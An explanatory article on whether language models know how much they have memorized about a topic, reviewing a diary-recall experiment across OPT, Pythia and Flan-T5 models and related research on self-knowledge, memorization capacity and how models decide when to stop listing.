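# Whether language models know how much they have memorized on a topic

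## How can one test whether a model knows how much it knows?

One way to test whether a model knows how much it knows is to train it on a set of documents about one person, ask it to recite them all, and check whether it stops after the last. *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (Prato, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes such a test using the diaries of thousands of fictitious people. Models that were big enough and had trained on enough examples recited all of a person's entries and then stopped. Smaller models stopped after a seemingly random number of entries. The researchers concluded that the larger models know how much they know.

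### What a model stores, and where

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Its predictions depend on its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and its size is the number of parameters it has. Training usually happens in stages. In pre-training, developers run the model on a large body of general text and adjust the parameters after each batch of predictions to make the words that actually came next a little more likely. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen dataset.

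A model can reproduce a document because training left enough of a trace in its parameters to make each next word the most likely one. Neither stage of training stores a separate copy of the document. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much such traces can hold. They trained models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, and calculated how much shorter an encoding of the strings became with the model's help. They found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of two to four bits across several such studies. At 3.6 bits, a model with 125 million parameters can hold about 450 million bits, or 56 megabytes.

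Morris and colleagues also distinguish memorization from generalization. A model that correctly gives the value of 2 to the power of 100 may have stored that line of text or worked out the answer, and the output alone is not enough to tell which. A test of memory therefore needs material that the model cannot work out.

Recall in this sense is closed-book. Many chatbots can search the web or read a document that the user pastes in, but the models in the experiments below had only the question and their own parameters.

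### Knowing an answer and knowing an extent

Self-knowledge here means a model's ability to tell what it knows or can do, as shown in its statements or behaviour. Most research on it has dealt with whether a model can tell if it knows the answer to a single question.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models at the AI company Anthropic to predict whether they knew the answer to a question. They had a model answer each of many trivia questions 30 times. If 20 answers to a question were right and 10 were wrong, they added 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know" to the training data. An extra output attached to the model then learned to estimate, from the question alone, the probability that the model would answer correctly. They called this P(IK), for "I know".

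The largest model tested, with 52 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.864 when predicting which trivia questions it could answer, using questions held back from training. AUROC is the chance that a question the model can answer gets a higher score than one it cannot, so guessing gives 0.5. The skill carried over unevenly to other tasks. After training on trivia alone, the same model scored 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.606 on completing stories.

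A model could get a high score of this kind just by learning which questions are hard for everybody, as Kadavath and colleagues pointed out. To check, they took two models of equal size that had been pre-trained on different text, and looked only at trivia questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. Model A gave an average P(IK) of 0.463 to the questions that only A got right and 0.408 to those that only B got right. Model B gave an average of 0.477 to the questions that only B got right and 0.409 to those that only A got right. So P(IK) depended partly on what the particular model knew, but the difference was only about six percentage points.

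In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested whether models recognize questions they cannot answer. They collected 1,032 questions without a definite answer, such as whether humanity is alone in the universe, and added 2,337 answerable ones on similar subjects. To detect when a model flagged a question as unanswerable, a program compared the replies of 20 models with a set of sentences that express uncertainty. They scored each model by F1, which combines the share of unanswerable questions it flagged with the share of its flags that were correct. GPT-4, the best model they tested, scored 75.47% on a sample of 100 questions, and two human volunteers averaged 84.93%.

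*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) points out that nobody can answer the questions this test treats as unanswerable. A model can therefore do well by recognizing a type of question, without any access to the limits of its own memory.

Researchers still ask models whether they can answer a given question. *AwarenessBench* (2026) does this in a separate conversation, so that the model cannot rely on an answer it has just written. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that all the models it tested were overconfident about their success at tasks, though most predicted it better than chance. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), two models of about 70 billion parameters learned to predict which of their own and each other's answers were correct, and neither had an advantage in predicting its own. This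 further weakens the 2022 evidence for a small model-specific signal.

None of these tests measures whether a model knows how much it knows about a topic. Answering whether Jupiter is a planet takes one fact, while reciting everything one has read on a subject takes many facts from many places, as well as a way to tell when the list is complete. A model could be good at judging whether it knows the answer to a single question and still be very bad at noticing when it has nothing left to add.

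### EpiK-Eval: facts scattered over many documents

A year before the diaries, the same team studied half of this problem. *EpiK-Eval* (Prato, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model can combine facts from separate training documents. There is reason to doubt that it can, because training rewards a model for predicting a text from the earlier part of the same text. *EpiK-Eval and the Role of Knowledge Consolidation in Language Models* (Prato) gives the example of two news articles, one announcing a celebrity wedding in Miami in six months' time and the other, half a year later, reporting a hurricane in Florida. Neither article helps to predict the other, so nothing in training pushes the model to connect them.

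EpiK-Eval used 1,800 very short generated stories, 100 for each of 18 tasks such as counting, ordering events or finding an exception. It trained one copy of each pre-trained model on whole stories and another on the same stories split into 6,800 single-sentence documents. Both copies then had to answer questions such as how many times Tom went fishing, reciting the whole story before giving the answer. The models came from the T5, Flan-T5 and OPT families and had up to about three billion parameters.

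The copies trained on pieces did far worse, almost entirely because they recited the stories less accurately. When they recited a story correctly, they reasoned about it as well as the other copies did. Both kinds of model had memorized their training material, making errors in at most 0.2% of recited sentences when asked questions from the training set. But on new questions, the models trained on pieces garbled sentences they had memorized perfectly. Larger models did better, but the team extrapolated that a model would need 172 billion parameters to recite the cut-up stories as well as a model with 80 million recited the whole ones, assuming that the improvement with size does not level off. The team concluded that language models mostly keep what they learn from different documents separate, and attributed this to the training objective.

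Two features of EpiK-Eval, both changed in the diary experiment, make it a poor test of whether a model knows how much it knows. First, every piece of a story had a title of the form "Tom's Vacation, Part 1/3", so each document revealed the total number of pieces. Second, the questions used as training examples were about other stories, which the team had left out of the training documents. The models therefore saw what an answer looks like, but never saw one built from pieces they had also stored.

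### The diary experiment, step by step

Prato and colleagues began by generating diaries from a template. Each entry has a title, such as "Tom's Diary Entry 1", that gives the diarist's name and the entry's number but not the total number of entries. One to eight lines follow, each stating one attribute of the day. The eight possible attributes have two values each: location (city or countryside), time (morning or evening), weather (sunny or rain), mood (happy or sad), restfulness (tired or rested), stress level (stressed or relaxed), physical activity (running or weight training) and whether the diarist meditated (yes or no). Prato and colleagues chose the attributes and values at random, without repeating an attribute within an entry. Each diarist has one to eight entries, with each number equally common.

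The experiment had to use invented data because a model may have been trained on any amount of text about a real topic, and nobody could say what a complete answer would be. With an invented diarist, the researchers know the exact answer. Random values also avoid the difficulty that Morris and colleagues describe, because a model cannot work out what the weather was in an invented diarist's third entry.

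Each diarist has one recall question, which asks for the full text of all that person's entries in order. The team put every diarist's entries in the training set, along with 90% of the recall questions and their answers. They split the remaining questions evenly between a validation set, which they used to decide when to stop training, and a test set for the final score. A model has therefore trained on every entry it needs for a test question, but never on those entries joined together as an answer. It can learn how the task works from the 90% of questions in the training set.

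| Diarists (rounded) | Entries | Questions for training | Questions for testing (and as many for validation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4,482 | 894 | 50 |
| 2,000 | 9,012 | 1,804 | 100 |
| 4,000 | 17,895 | 3,577 | 199 |
| 8,000 | 36,000 | 7,200 | 400 |
| 16,000 | 72,000 | 14,400 | 800 |
| 32,000 | 144,000 | 28,800 | 1,600 |
| 64,000 | 288,000 | 57,600 | 3,200 |

Prato and colleagues mention six datasets, but their appendix lists these seven, which matches repeated doubling from 1,000 to 64,000. The smallest test set has only 50 questions, so a single answer changes the score by two percentage points. A larger dataset makes the task harder because the model has more diaries to memorize, but also easier because it has more worked examples to learn from.

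Even the largest dataset would fill only a small part of a model's capacity. It contains about 1.3 million attribute lines, each of which needs at most four bits, three to identify the attribute and one for its value. The total is roughly five million bits, not counting the names. That is about 1% of the capacity of a model with 125 million parameters, although pre-training has already used some of that capacity.

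At first, the team trained the models on the entries and then on the questions. The models forgot the diaries while learning the task, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. They also overfitted the example questions, memorizing those particular answers instead of learning a method that would work for other diarists. Training on entries and questions together prevented both problems.

The models came from three publicly available families: OPT from Meta (7 million to 2.7 billion parameters), Pythia from the research group EleutherAI (70 million to 2.8 billion) and Flan-T5 from Google (80 million to 3 billion). All were small even for 2024. The models needed many passes over the diaries to memorize them, and the team did not check whether they could still handle ordinary language afterwards.

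Take a diarist called Nora who has three entries. In training, the model sees these as three unconnected documents, scattered among thousands of others:

> **Nora's Diary Entry 1**
> Weather: Rain
> Mood: Happy

> **Nora's Diary Entry 2**
> Time: Evening

> **Nora's Diary Entry 3**
> Location: City
> Meditated: No
> Weather: Sunny

The recall question is "Recall all of Nora's diary entries, in order." Three possible answers:

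| Answer | Entries in the answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Entry 1 (Weather: Rain; Mood: Happy), Entry 2 (Time: Evening), Entry 3 (Location: City; Meditated: No; Weather: Sunny) | Correct |
| One entry too few | Entry 1 and Entry 2 as above, then nothing | Wrong |
| One entry made up | All three entries as above, then Entry 4 (Time: Morning; Mood: Sad) | Wrong |

The score is exact-match accuracy, the share of recall questions that a model answers with the right number of entries and no errors. If the model recites all three of Nora's entries but wrongly says she was sad in the first, the whole answer counts as wrong. A low score can therefore come from misremembering the content or from stopping at the wrong place. Prato and colleagues also counted separately how many entries each model recited. A model that remembered every line but stopped at random, or always after the same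 number of entries, would get about one question in eight right.

In the standard setup described so far, every entry is a separate document. For comparison, the team trained a second group of models in a simplified setup that merges all of a diarist's entries into one document, which amounts to training on the answers themselves. The difference in accuracy between the two setups shows how much accuracy is lost when the information is scattered. EpiK-Eval makes the same comparison.

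The setups also differ in whether the model sees where a diary ends. In the simplified setup, the model sees Nora's diary end after the third entry and can memorize the ending along with the rest. In the standard setup, no document marks the third entry as the last, and the only sign is that a fourth never appears. A model that stops in the right place for a test diarist has somehow used that absence, or something correlated with it.

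### Stopping correctly is not stating a count

Prato and colleagues ask a model to recite the diary entries, never to say how many there are, and infer whether it knows the count from where it stops. They reason that a model without that knowledge would sometimes recite too few entries and sometimes too many. If it consistently recites the right number, then in their words "the model must know how many diary entries it knows".

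People often stop in the right place without knowing the count. Someone who knows a song by heart stops after the last line, but may not know how many lines it has until they count them. Reciting the song and giving the number of its lines are separate abilities, so a test of one is weak evidence about the other. A model might likewise stop after Nora's last entry because it has nothing to continue with, which is one of several ways to stop correctly without storing the number three anywhere.

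The published summaries of the study differ on this point. According to the abstract in the 2024 conference proceedings, all the tested models can perform the task if they are large enough, which is what the experiment measured. The 2025 abstract's statement that the models "demonstrate an understanding of how much they know" is an interpretation. Others commonly summarize the study as showing that models can estimate how many documents they have memorized. This goes further still, because an estimate is a self-report, a model's answer to a direct question about its own knowledge, and the experiment collected no self-reports.

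A direct test would have been easy to add by asking the model how many entries Nora wrote and requiring the number before it recited any. EpiK-Eval did contain counting questions, but the model first wrote out the whole story and could then count from its own text.

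## Does recall of the right number of entries improve with model size?

In all three families, larger models recalled the right number of entries more often than smaller ones, but the improvement began at different sizes. An OPT model with 125 million parameters answered 92% of the recall questions correctly on one of the larger datasets, while Flan-T5 models showed no improvement below 783 million parameters. Pre-training and the amount of training data also made a difference, and the experiment only partly separates their effects from the effect of size.

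### Accuracy in the three families

Prato and colleagues fine-tuned fifteen models. The OPT and Pythia models are decoder-only, so a single network reads the question and continues the text with an answer. Flan-T5 is an encoder-decoder model, in which an encoder network reads the question and a decoder network writes the answer. Each of these two networks holds about half of the model's parameters.

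| Family | Sizes tested (M = million, B = billion) | Accuracy in the standard setup |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 7M, 125M, 350M, 1.3B, 2.7B | The 7M model peaks at 4,000 diarists and then declines. The 125M model keeps improving up to 64,000. |
| Pythia | 70M, 160M, 410M, 1B, 1.4B, 2.8B | Little gain below 410M |
| Flan-T5 | 77M, 248M, 783M, 2.8B | Improves only from 783M, and only with 32,000 or 64,000 diarists |

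The smallest OPT model's curve would make sense if the extra worked examples helped at first and the extra diaries then became more than it could handle. The 125-million-parameter model never reached that point.

Prato and colleagues suggest that Flan-T5 lags because its parameters are split between an encoder and a decoder. This may explain the difference from Pythia, because the decoder of the 783-million-parameter Flan-T5 model is about as large as the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, and the two families start to improve at these sizes. It does not explain the difference from OPT, because the 248-million-parameter Flan-T5 model did not improve on any dataset, even though its decoder is about as large as the whole 125-million-parameter OPT model.

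### Pre-trained and random starting parameters

To find out why the families differ, the team trained two copies of a small model from each on the 32,000 diarists. One copy started from its pre-trained parameters. The other started from random parameters, so its only training data was diaries and recall questions.

| Starting parameters | OPT-125M | Pythia-70M | Flan-T5 Small (77M) |
|---|---|---|---|
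| Pre-trained | 91.94% | 21.56% | 13.12% |
| Random | 82.19% | 45.50% | 12.06% |

These scores need a baseline. The following one is a calculation from the design, not a figure from the paper. Suppose that a model recites every entry perfectly but stops at a point unrelated to the true number of entries. Call the probability that it stops after *k* entries *q(k)*. Each true number from one to eight is equally common, so the probability that the model stops at the right place is

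*q(1)* × 1/8 + *q(2)* × 1/8 + … + *q(8)* × 1/8,

which is at most 1/8, or 12.5%. Any error in an entry lowers the score further, as does running on to a ninth entry.

Stopping at random would give about 200 correct answers on the 1,600 test questions (12.5%), with a standard error (the typical variation due to chance) of about 13 answers, or 0.8 percentage points. The two Flan-T5 Small models got 210 and 193 right, both within one standard error of that baseline. The pre-trained Pythia model got 345 right, which is poor but about eleven standard errors above the baseline.

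The Flan-T5 scores also suggest that the model recalled the diary entries well but not where the diaries ended. If a quarter of its answers had contained a mistake in the entries, random stopping would have produced only about 150 correct answers.

Starting from random parameters more than doubled Pythia's accuracy, so the architecture and number of parameters cannot fully explain the pre-trained model's low score. Prato and colleagues conclude that the pre-trained parameters were partly responsible, because the model memorized the training material and the example answers but did not generalize to new diarists. They could not explain why the larger pre-trained Pythia models avoided this problem.

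In OPT, pre-training had the opposite effect and raised the score by almost ten points. But the randomly initialized copy still scored 82%, so a model can learn to stop at the right entry without any general knowledge of language or the world.

Flan-T5 Small failed from both starting points, so its pre-training is not the cause. Prato and colleagues think the likely cause is the architecture or unsuitable training settings. They searched thoroughly for good settings, but used the same learning rate (how much each training step changes the parameters) for all four Flan-T5 sizes, while lowering it for larger models in the other families. The architecture does not rule out the ability, since the Flan-T5 model with 783 million parameters did improve.

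The table compares only one small model per family, and the models differ in both size and design. OPT-125M beat Pythia-70M by 37 points when both started from random parameters, but it also had almost twice as many parameters.

### When one document holds the whole diary

All models did better in the simplified setup, where a single document holds all of a diarist's entries, and the Flan-T5 models were nearly perfect. The smallest Flan-T5 model can thus store a whole diary, understand the recall question and stop at the end, if it has seen the end in training. Its accuracy falls from nearly 100% to about 13% when the same entries are spread across separate documents.

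This gap between the setups shrinks as models grow. Flan-T5 Small loses more than 80 points on the dataset of 32,000 diarists, and Flan-T5 models start to close the gap only at 783 million parameters. OPT-125M scores 92% on the same dataset in the standard setup, so its gap is at most eight points.

The team used the same training settings in both setups, so the settings were good enough for memorizing and reciting diaries, but they may have been wrong for the harder task of learning where a scattered diary ends. EpiK-Eval also found that models recalled scattered information less well. But in the diary experiment, a fairly small model overcame most of the difficulty after training on tens of thousands of worked examples built from entries it had also memorized.

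### How many entries the models recited

Prato and colleagues compared the number of entries in each answer with the true number, mostly for models trained on entries by 8,000 diarists. Small OPT and Pythia models recited a seemingly random number of entries, while larger ones usually recited the right number. No Flan-T5 model did so reliably with 8,000 diarists, but the larger ones came closer with 32,000.

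The team made the same comparison for the lines within an entry. Small OPT and Pythia models again produced a seemingly random number of lines, so their low accuracy on the number of entries is partly a failure to remember the entries themselves, and is weak evidence about whether they know how many there are. The smallest Flan-T5 models usually gave each entry the right number of lines but still recited the wrong number of entries. A model can memorize where an entry ends, unlike where a diary ends, because the entry's last line is the end of a training document. The smallest Flan-T5 models are therefore the clearest case of models that remember the entries but do not know how many there are.

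Longer diaries did not lead to more errors, which surprised the team. If a model got each entry right 99% of the time, independently of the others, about 1% of its one-entry answers and 8% of its eight-entry answers would contain a mistake. But the test set for 8,000 diarists has only 400 questions, or about 50 for each number of entries. The standard error of that seven-point difference is therefore about four points, and the team could easily have missed it. Eight entries is also a short list, and Prato and colleagues say performance might drop with many more.

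Longer entries were also no more error-prone than shorter ones. The team checked only recited entries that exist in the true diary, because an invented entry, such as a fourth for a diarist with only three, has no correct version to compare it with. They expect that much longer entries would eventually cause errors.

### How much of this is due to size?

The number of worked examples grows with the number of diaries, so the results from the larger datasets do not show which of the two matters. The Flan-T5 models may improve at 32,000 diarists because of the 28,800 examples of how to answer. The additional diaries themselves are unlikely to help, since they only add to what the model must remember, but the experiment never varied the number of examples and the number of diaries separately. The experiment supports the conclusion that a model needs enough parameters and enough practice at the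 task.

The team also did not train every model on every dataset. They did not train the largest Flan-T5 model on the largest datasets, the only ones on which the Flan-T5 family improved. Most of the evidence that Flan-T5 improves with size therefore comes from one model, which has 783 million parameters.

The results for the smallest datasets are also imprecise. The 1,000-diarist dataset has 50 test questions, and random stopping would score 12.5% on them with a standard error of almost five points. A model that answered 10 of the 50 correctly, or 20%, could easily have been stopping at random. The 4,000-diarist dataset, where the smallest OPT model peaked, has 199 test questions and a standard error of up to 3.5 points.

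Other research makes it plausible that some small models would fail however long they trained. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* describes experiments on models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models reliably learned tasks that were rare in the training data. In the smaller ones, common tasks crowded out the rare ones. This may not be what happened with the diaries, because recall questions made up a sixth of the training documents and their answers were much longer than single entries.

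### The 7-million-parameter OPT model

In the OPT family, the case for a minimum size depends heavily on the smallest model. On the 32,000 diarists, the 125-million-parameter model scored 92%, so models up to 21 times larger could gain at most eight points. The only smaller OPT model has 7 million parameters, and its origin is unclear. Meta's released OPT models start at 125 million parameters, and the appendix to the diary paper gives the small model's exact size (7,490,560 parameters) and learning rate but not its source.

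The size does at least reveal a likely design. The settings file for the released 125-million model on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, lists a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens (words and pieces of words) and a maximum text length of 2,048 tokens. A model with these values and four layers, each 128 numbers wide, has exactly the right number of parameters:

| Part of the model | Parameters |
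|---|---|
| Vocabulary: 50,272 tokens × 128 | 6,434,816 |
| Positions in the text: 2,050 (including two reserved) × 128 | 262,400 |
| Four layers of 198,272 | 793,088 |
| Final normalization step | 256 |
| **Total** | **7,490,560** |

The same calculation with the larger model's settings gives 125,239,296, which also matches the appendix. The 7-million model therefore almost certainly has the OPT design, but this does not establish who trained it or on what text. Researchers at Meta trained similar models of that size. *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports on models with the OPT architecture from 8 million parameters upward, but their vocabulary of 65,536 tokens covered images and speech as well as text. At a width of 128, that vocabulary alone would take up 8.4 million parameters, so the 7-million model is not one of them.

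If the small model was pre-trained differently from the others, comparing it with the 125-million-parameter model mixes the effect of size with the effect of pre-training. The results for Pythia show that the effect of pre-training can be large.

The breakdown also shows that 86% of the model's parameters just represent its vocabulary. The four layers that process text have about 0.8 million parameters. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, those layers could hold about 2.9 million bits. The attribute lines of 4,000 diarists amount to about 0.3 million bits and those of 8,000 to about 0.6 million, so the model's accuracy began to fall long before the diaries could have filled those layers. Prato and colleagues suspect that small models lack the capacity to develop the internal mechanisms for the task. That explanation fits this estimate better than a lack of storage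 does.

### Two abstracts and no replication

According to the 2024 conference abstract, every tested model can do the task with enough scale. This must refer to model families, since several individual models failed. The claim is well supported for OPT and Pythia, but less so for Flan-T5.

The 2025 abstract goes further and suggests that "awareness of knowledge may be a generalizable attribute of LLMs", though it calls for more research to confirm this. The evidence comes from three families of small models, tested on a single kind of invented topic after each model had trained on hundreds or thousands of worked answers for that kind of topic. The paper acknowledges that the models may not be able to gauge their knowledge of other topics.

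No published work seems to replicate the experiment or test it on larger models. Prato and colleagues wrote that they lacked the computing power to go beyond about three billion parameters, so their finding that the ability improves with size covers only models that are tiny by 2026 standards.

The nearest later work, *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), addresses a related question about real facts. It presents ElephantBench, a closed-book test of little-known facts with more than one verified account. Another language model judges whether an answer contains all, some, or none of the accounts. Any incorrect account makes the whole answer a failure, much as an invented entry does in the diary test. The benchmark also reports the share of complete answers among those with at least one verified account and no errors.

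This measures completeness against what is known in the world, whereas the diary test measures it against what the model has memorized. A model that gives two of three accounts may never have memorized the third, in which case it was right to stop after two.

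## Does stopping at the right entry show that a model knows how much it knows?

Stopping at the right entry shows that a model has some information about where a diary ends, but not what form that information takes. The model might store the number of entries, check after each entry whether it remembers another, or remember the highest number in that diarist's titles. All three would produce the same correct answers, but some come closer than others to the model knowing how much it knows.

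### The argument and its gap

Prato and colleagues infer that the larger models know how many entries they have memorized, because these models rarely recite too few or too many. The weak point is the assumption that only knowing this number could keep a model from stopping too early or too late.

After each entry, the model either begins another title or ends its answer. With Nora's three entries, it continues after the first two and stops after the third. Anything that makes it stop there and not earlier is enough for a correct answer.

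### Three ways to stop after the last entry

The model might have a stored total. Training on Nora's entries would associate the number three with her name, and the model would compare that number with the number of entries recited so far or with the number in the latest title. This is knowing how much one knows in the ordinary sense, because the model would have the total before it began to recite and could in principle report it or use it to compare Nora with another diarist.

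The model might instead check whether the next entry is familiar. After the third entry, "Nora's Diary Entry 4" would call up no memorized text, so the model would stop. At each point it would know whether it had more to recite, which is a limited kind of self-knowledge. But it would never represent the total number of entries, and it could find out how much it knew only by reciting to the end.

Or the model might remember the highest number, since the titles are numbered. If it has never seen a number above 3 after "Nora's Diary Entry", it can stop at 3. This is knowledge about Nora's diary, and it matches how many entries the model has memorized only because the numbers start at 1 and have no gaps. Someone who has read only the twelfth volume of an encyclopedia knows that there are at least twelve volumes, even though they have read only one of them.

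The way OPT and Pythia were trained makes the highest number easy to learn. Each time such a model trains on one of Nora's entries, it has to predict the number in the title. The best prediction gives 1, 2 and 3 a probability of one third each and 4 a probability of zero, so memorizing the entries includes memorizing the range of their numbers. The model still has to learn to use that range earlier, when it either starts a new title or stops, and the worked examples could teach it to do so.

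In Flan-T5's training, by contrast, the encoder received the first line of each entry, including the number, and the decoder then produced the whole entry. The decoder could copy the number, so training did not reward it for remembering which numbers belonged to Nora. This might explain why the smallest Flan-T5 models recited the wrong number of entries, even though the entries were the right length. Prato and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, the larger Flan-T5 model that did improve may have used something other than memory of the numbers, such as a familiarity check.

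The team acknowledges that the mechanism is unknown. They also note that knowing how much one knows about a topic is different from understanding it, and that gauging everything it has learned would be much harder for a model than gauging one short diary. They believe the amount of information on a topic matters more than the kind of topic. But if the models rely on the highest entry number, the kind of topic matters a great deal, because documents about a real person or event are rarely numbered from one.

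### Continuing from part of an answer

In a further test, Prato and colleagues gave OPT and Pythia models trained on the largest dataset a recall question followed by part of an answer:

| Case | Text supplied after the question | How the models continued |
|---|---|---|
| A | The second entry | Third entry, fourth entry and so on |
| B | The first entry, then the third | Fourth entry, fifth entry and so on |
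| C | The first half of the first entry | Rest of the first entry, then the second and so on |
| D | The first half of the first entry, then the second entry | Third entry, fourth entry and so on |
| E | The last entry, then the first | Second entry, third entry and so on, but with some entries missing, including the last |

In cases A, B and D, the models continued from the latest entry regardless of how many entries the answer already contained, so they do not choose the next entry by its position in the answer. We can infer little from this about how they stop.

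The end of the answer would be informative. Suppose that the supplied text is Nora's second entry, as in case A, and the model adds the third, so the answer contains two entries. A model that compared a stored total of three with the number of entries in the answer would make up a fourth. A model would stop if it used the highest number, a familiarity check, or a comparison between a stored total and the number in the latest title. Prato and colleagues report that the models continued "seamlessly" in cases A to D, but they don't report where the models stopped or give success rates.

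Case E is harder to interpret. If the supplied text gives Nora's third entry and then her first, the model adds the second, bringing the answer to three entries. A model counting them against a stored total would stop there, without repeating the third entry in its usual place after the second. A model relying only on a familiarity check, or only on the highest number, would recite the third entry again. Its absence at the end therefore seems to favor a stored total, but a model that avoids repeating itself would also omit it.

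None of this explains why other entries went missing. One possible reason is that a diary's last entry always comes just before the end of the answer in the worked examples, so its presence in the text makes stopping more likely. Whatever the cause, the models' choices depend on more than the latest title.

### Would errors accumulate?

A familiarity check involves one decision per entry, so a longer diary offers more chances to go wrong. The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from the paper. Suppose that each decision to continue or stop is right 98% of the time, that errors are independent, and that the entries themselves contain no mistakes. The probability of a correct answer for a diary with *k* entries is then 0.98 to the power of *k*:

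| Entries | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy | 98% | 96% | 92% | 85% |

The average over lengths from one to eight is 91%, close to OPT-125M's score on 32,000 diarists, so a 2% error rate per decision is realistic for a good model.

Prato and colleagues found no such decline. The results they show for 8,000 diarists rest on only about 50 test questions for each number of entries, so a 13-point drop in a single model could have gone unnoticed. But they report the same trend on the other datasets. The largest has about 400 test questions for each number of entries, enough that a 13-point drop would be hard to miss.

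A familiarity check could produce even a perfectly flat curve, because the decisions need not be equally hard. A model that has memorized a diary well can easily recognize that there is a second entry. The hard part may be noticing that there are no more entries after the last one, and the model has to do that only once per diary. A model that always continued correctly and stopped correctly 92% of the time would score 92% at every length, except perhaps at eight, where it could learn that no diary is longer. All its mistakes would be extra entries. A wrong total or a wrong highest number could make a model write either too many entries or too few, so it would help to know how the larger models' remaining errors divide between the two.

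### How models list several answers

Prato and colleagues did not look inside their models, but other researchers have done so for related tasks. A language model represents each word or piece of a word in a text with a long list of numbers, called its internal state, which is updated by a series of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier in the text, and a feed-forward part then works on each word or piece separately. The state after the last layer determines the probabilities of the next word.

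In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) studied how two language models, one with seven billion parameters and one with eight billion, list facts from memory. They asked for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three movies with an actor, and kept only the lists in which all three answers were correct. They then converted the output of individual layers directly into scores for possible next words, to see which answers each layer made more or less likely.

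At every step, the feed-forward parts raised the scores of all three answers, including those already given. In later layers, attention to the earlier answers lowered those answers' scores again. To check this, Yan and Jia also blocked attention to the earlier answers and measured how the feed-forward output changed. They found that attention to the earlier answers lowered those answers' scores and raised the scores of new ones.

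With this mechanism, a model could do a familiarity check on an unordered list by stopping when suppression leaves no strong candidate. The mechanism could also explain why the last entry did not appear again in case E. But Yan and Jia's prompts all asked for exactly three answers, so the models did not have to judge when they had run out. Yan and Jia also kept only correct lists, which excluded the cases in which a model ran out too early and made something up.

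Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, did study stopping, though with items in view instead of in memory. They showed a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, a row of panels that each held a shape and a letter, and asked for the letter inside each heart, for example. To learn how the model kept track of its progress, they copied its internal state from one list to another. In the list they copied from, the model had already given letters from panels 2 and 4. In the other list it had given none, and the matching shapes were in panels 1, 2, 3 and 6. Each possible form of progress predicts a different next answer:

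- If the copied state means "two answers given", the model skips two matches and names the letter in panel 3.
- If it means "panels 2 and 4 done", the model names the letter in panel 1.
- If it means "done up to panel 4", the model names the letter in panel 6.

When Gandikota and colleagues copied the state from layer 20, the model named the letter in panel 6 in 98.4% of cases. The model also had a count, since states copied from layers 13 to 18 mostly produced the answer in panel 3, but by the layers where it chose the next panel, it relied on position instead. It then took the nearest remaining match, or stopped if there was none. Replacing the output of certain attention heads, the separate units that make up attention, made every finished list continue and 96.8% of unfinished ones stop.

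So a model can end a list correctly by finding nothing left to add, without comparing a count to a total. It is uncertain whether the diary models do this, because searching memory for another entry is different from searching an image for another heart.

### Recognizing a name

A familiarity check needs an internal signal for whether the model remembers something. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for one in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about attributes of basketball players, movies, cities and songs, and classed a name as known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got them all wrong. They examined the model's internal state at the end of the name with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents that state as a few active features out of thousands.

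Some features were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones, across all four categories. Artificially increasing an "unknown" feature made the smaller model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and could also make it decline a question about a famous player. Increasing a "known" feature made the model invent facts about a player who does not exist.

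When asked directly whether it was sure it knew a name, the model leaned toward "yes" even for unknown names, and increasing the features changed this only slightly. Ferrando and colleagues caution that a model that recognizes names may not have other kinds of self-knowledge. They wrote in their 2024 abstract that models "might have self-knowledge" and in the 2025 conference version that models "can have" it.

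The features make a familiarity check more plausible, but they mark a whole person or movie as known or unknown, so Nora would count as known. To stop after her third entry, a model would need a similar signal for the combination of her name and the number 4.

Later work has also weakened the claim that models rely on these particular features. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, confirmed that the features distinguish known from unknown names. Increasing the "unknown" feature by the published method also raised the model's refusal rate in their test from 33% to 79%, but this method pushes the feature far beyond any value it takes on ordinary text. Setting it to a high but natural value raised refusals by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Giving the feature the value it had for a matching unknown name reproduced only 12% of the normal difference in refusals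 between known and unknown names.

Che and Li also tested a broader signal, the difference between the average internal states for known and unknown names. Removing this signal at the end of the name eliminated 61% of the normal difference in Gemma but only 7% in Llama, while adding it reproduced 27% in Gemma and 89% in Llama. Models seem to carry familiarity information that can affect whether they answer, but a single feature holds little of it. Researchers do not yet know how much the models depend on this information.

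### Estimating knowledge from a name alone

A stored total would have to be available before the model recites anything. The closest evidence comes from *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (Gottesman and Geva, 2024), which tested whether a model's internal state at the end of a name can be used to predict how much the model knows about that person, place or thing. Gottesman and Geva trained a small program, called a probe, to make this prediction. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the internal state and converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1.

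Gottesman and Geva used 3,472 names, with an average of 5.3 questions each, and trained a probe to predict the share of questions about each name the model would answer correctly. On names left out of training, the probe's predictions correlated with actual accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68, depending on the model. A name's popularity, measured by views of its Wikipedia page, correlated with accuracy at 0.32 at most, so the probe was detecting more than popularity. When they fine-tuned a model separately on Wikipedia paragraphs about each of 20 subjects, the probe's score for that subject rose by 0.18 on average and the model's accuracy by 0.16.

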